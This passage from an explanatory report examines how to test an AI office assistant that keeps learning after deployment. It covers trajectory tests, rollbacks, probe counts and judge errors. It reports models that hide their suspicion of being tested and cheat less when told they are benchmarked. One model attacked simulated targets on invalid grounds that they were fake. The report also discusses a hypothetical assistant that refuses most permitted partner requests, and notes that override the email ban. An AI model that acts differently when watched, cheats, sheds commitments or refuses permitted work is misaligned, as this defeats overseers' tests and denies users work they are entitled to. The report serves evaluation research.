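Asking a fresh copy of the model can expose a doubtful reading of the email ban, but only if someone thinks to ask about that case. The company also needs to check routinely whether the assistant still keeps its commitments after months of learning. The developer's pre-release safety test can't show this, because the model had not yet learned anything about partners. Liang and colleagues' experiments showed that notes alone can make a cautious model act without checking.

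Fazl Barez's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains how test results become outdated. Barez imagines a coding assistant whose weights change as it works. At release, it refuses to write malware. Some users then object to its refusals, many with legitimate reasons, and the model gradually learns to refuse less. After thousands of conversations, the release report no longer describes the model accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

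Barez limits this argument to changes in weights, because text memory is easier to repair. But old test results are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave after it has filled its memory with notes.

### Testing the whole path

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing how an agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Testers would run copies of the agent through long stretches of simulated work. They could script the tasks, simulate users who react to the agent, or let the agent choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would pause each copy's learning and test what it can do and what it tends to do. They would also use the results to train a monitor to forecast, for example, whether another month of similar work would push refusals below a set level.

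They identify two reasons this might fail. Tiny differences between two memories could grow into large differences in behaviour, as small measurement errors do in weather forecasts. An agent could also settle into one of several stable patterns, some of which the simulations never reach. Good results cannot rule out either problem, however many there are, though a single example can prove that one exists.

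In the conference keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2025) points out that current safety tests assume a fixed model and take too many resources to repeat continually. One suggestion is metamorphic testing, which checks that an irrelevant change doesn't affect the answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change, and the office assistant should treat lawyers at two partner firms alike, whatever the current email policy says. Another suggestion is to run classifiers while the model is in use. In an updated version of the talk, Chan (2026) adds that classifiers reading a model's internal activity can perform about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. According to the slides, nobody had yet applied either method to continual learning, and neither is likely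 to be enough alone.

Barez asks for limits on how far a model may drift from its tested state, logs of what it learns, and a separation between the parts that hold safety behaviour and the parts that learn. He also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update. None of these proposals is fully developed. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that a model's main refusal direction can move without the model becoming less safe, so checking refusal mechanisms could mislead.

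Researchers have carried out only parts of this programme. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote a position paper, and the precedents it cites are a few narrow benchmarks and a model that forecasts behaviour within a single context. Al-Tawaha and colleagues came closest for agent memory, using frozen snapshots and fixed probes, but they measured safety and not whether the agents had learned anything useful. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, is a useful example to follow. It scores each update against the starting version, counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage. It also repeats the training with another random seed, which helps to separate the effect of the order of updates from chance.

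### A test for the office assistant

The company could combine these methods, although nobody has tried the whole combination:

1. Save a version of everything that shapes the assistant's behaviour, including the model release, its instructions, the protected rules, its notes and its search settings.
2. Load a read-only copy into a mock office with a fake mailbox, so that a probe can't send a real email or leave a note behind.
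3. Run a fixed probe set on that copy, including requests that would break a commitment, permitted requests and tasks that need a new concept.
4. Run the same probes without the accumulated notes. Both runs must include the protected rules, or the comparison would also measure the loss of the email ban.
5. Compare the results with the first version as well as the previous one, because a series of small declines can add up.
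6. If the results cross a limit, stop the learning and restore the last version that passed.

Tests benefit from real saved memories because realistic substitutes are hard to make. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that months of work contain chains of events in which one decision leads to the next, and a synthetic memory of the same size may lack them. Testing with saved memories avoids this problem but costs more.

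Tests on a fixed schedule can miss a sudden change. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested image classifiers after every update and found that their performance dropped sharply just after they moved to a new task. The company should therefore also test after events such as a new permission, a new model release or a large rewrite of the notes.

Saved versions help locate a fault. If the latest of 16 versions fails and the fault has persisted since it first appeared, the company can find the first bad version in about four rounds by testing a version halfway back, then repeatedly halving the remaining range. For models that learn in their weights, Anthropic has proposed a similar practice of rewinding fine-tuning as far as necessary when checks reveal misalignment.

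A rollback to the last version that passed testing must restore the assistant's old notes but keep its protected rules current. If that version dates from Monday and a manager withdrew a permission on Tuesday, restoring everything would bring the permission back. Someone should also review the notes written since Monday before the assistant learns from them again.

### Scoring safety and learning together

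The test also has to show that the assistant learned, because an assistant that stores nothing would pass every safety probe. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes a benchmark that separates a model's initial ability from its improvement through experience, since a model can score well without learning. For the office assistant, the improvement is its success rate on tasks involving new concepts when it has its notes, minus its rate without them.

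Permitted actions need a score too. An assistant could keep the ban by refusing anything that mentions a partner, much as Mistral became overcautious after training on refusals. Suppose four assistants produced these invented results, in percent:

| Assistant | Ban kept | New-concept tasks completed | Permitted actions completed | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stores nothing | 100 | 10 | 95 | 68 |
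| Lets partner notes override the ban | 70 | 90 | 95 | 85 |
| Refuses most partner requests | 100 | 40 | 30 | 57 |
| Learns and keeps the ban | 100 | 88 | 94 | 94 |

The assistant that breaks the ban ranks second by average score. Each score therefore needs its own minimum. All three scores must also come from the same saved version of the assistant, or the company could combine a safety score from the first week with a knowledge score from the sixth month.

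Some probes can test both whether the assistant learned a new concept and whether it kept an earlier commitment. For example, a colleague might ask the assistant to get a contract draft to a partner. The assistant should put the draft in the shared folder and not email it. An assistant that learned nothing wouldn't know about the folder, and one that applied the new concept too broadly might email the draft.

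### How many probes are enough?

If the assistant's true violation rate is *p* and the probes are independent, the chance that it keeps the ban in all 300 probes that test it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so if the assistant commits no violations, the upper 95% bound on its violation rate is about 1%. For *n* probes without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. With 40 probes, the number Al-Tawaha and colleagues used in their main experiments, the bound would be about 7%.

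Detecting a change takes more probes. To compare an old violation rate *p*₁ with a new rate *p*₂, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). For a rise from 1% to 3%, the formula gives 764 probes in each arm. A common refinement raises this to 768, so the company needs roughly 770.

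That figure assumes each version is tested on a separate set of probes. Using the same probes for both can reduce the number needed, because the company can see which answers changed. If the new version fails every probe the old one failed, plus some others, about 390 probes are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, sharing probes doesn't reduce the number.

Similar probes provide less information than their number suggests. If the 300 probes consist of 30 situations with ten wordings each, and *r* is the correlation between results within a situation, the effective number is

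300 / [1 + (10 − 1)*r*]

With *r* at 0.5, this is about 55. A test with no failures then gives an upper bound of roughly 5% on the failure rate, and detecting the rise from 1% to 3% takes about 4,200 probes per arm. Adding situations would help much more than adding wordings.

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 12 independent monthly tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. Reusing the same probes makes the tests dependent and usually lowers this figure, but the figure stays above 5%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 12, which raises the number of probes needed per arm from 770 to about 1,340.

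Repeated attempts can also make an unsafe assistant look safe. If ten versions each break the ban on 1% of probes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will get through 300 independent probes without a violation. A company that kept adjusting the assistant until it passed could therefore choose a version that was merely lucky. The company should confirm the result on probes it didn't use while making the adjustments.

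For less serious commitments, the company could set a fixed limit instead of comparing two measured rates. Suppose it rolls back the assistant whenever the assistant fails seven or more of 300 independent probes. It would wrongly roll back an assistant with a 1% violation rate about 3% of the time, and correctly roll back one with a 3% rate about 80% of the time. For the email ban, one confirmed violation should be enough to stop the learning.

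### Rare failures, old probes and mistaken judges

Even a 1% bound is too high for some commitments. Ruling out a violation rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent probes without a failure. Testers can find problems faster by concentrating on dangerous requests, but the failure rate they measure then no longer applies to ordinary work. Passing every probe is also evidence only about situations like those tested, and the agent may later face different ones, such as a merger or a new kind of partner.

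Probes can become outdated too. If the company decides to allow email to approved partners, the assistant will fail a probe whose expected answer is a refusal, even though it is following the new policy. The company should date each expected answer and link it to the rule behind it. When it replaces a probe, it can run the new one on old saved versions of the assistant so that their results can still be compared with those of newer versions. Metamorphic tests may last longer, because they check for consistent treatment instead of one fixed answer.

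Chan also warns that models may overfit to repeated tests. Read-only copies stop the assistant from learning directly from the probes, but its designers could still tune its memory to pass them. A second probe set that the designers never see would help.

Where possible, software should grade the outcome. It can check whether an email went outside the company, but a model or a person may have to judge whether a reply made an unauthorised promise. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels about 91% of the time but still raised many false alarms. When violations are rare, most of the replies flagged by a fairly accurate judge can be safe. If 1% of replies are violations and the judge catches all of them but also flags 5% of safe replies, the reported violation rate will be about 6%, and only about one flag in six will be correct. People should therefore check the flagged replies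 and a random sample of the others.

### When the assistant recognises the test

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easier to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Models don't always disclose this suspicion. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

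A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity. A judge linked the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look safer.

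In a small experiment, awareness of being tested made a model look better behaved. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and the comparison used only one environment, which was designed to tempt models to cheat.

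*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. It compared agents' responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may partly explain peralice's result, since the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. But the two studies used different tasks, and the models themselves may also explain the difference.

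A test could therefore make the office assistant look either safer or less safe than it is. The company could estimate this effect by running some probes twice, once unchanged and once with a line stating what the probe measures. A large difference between the two results would mean that the ordinary result also depends on what the assistant guesses about the probe. The company should build probes from real past requests and compare the results with logs of similar everyday requests.

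If the assistant emails a contract from the mock office and reasons that the recipient isn't real, the company should still count it as a violation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. In their simulations, Claude Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.
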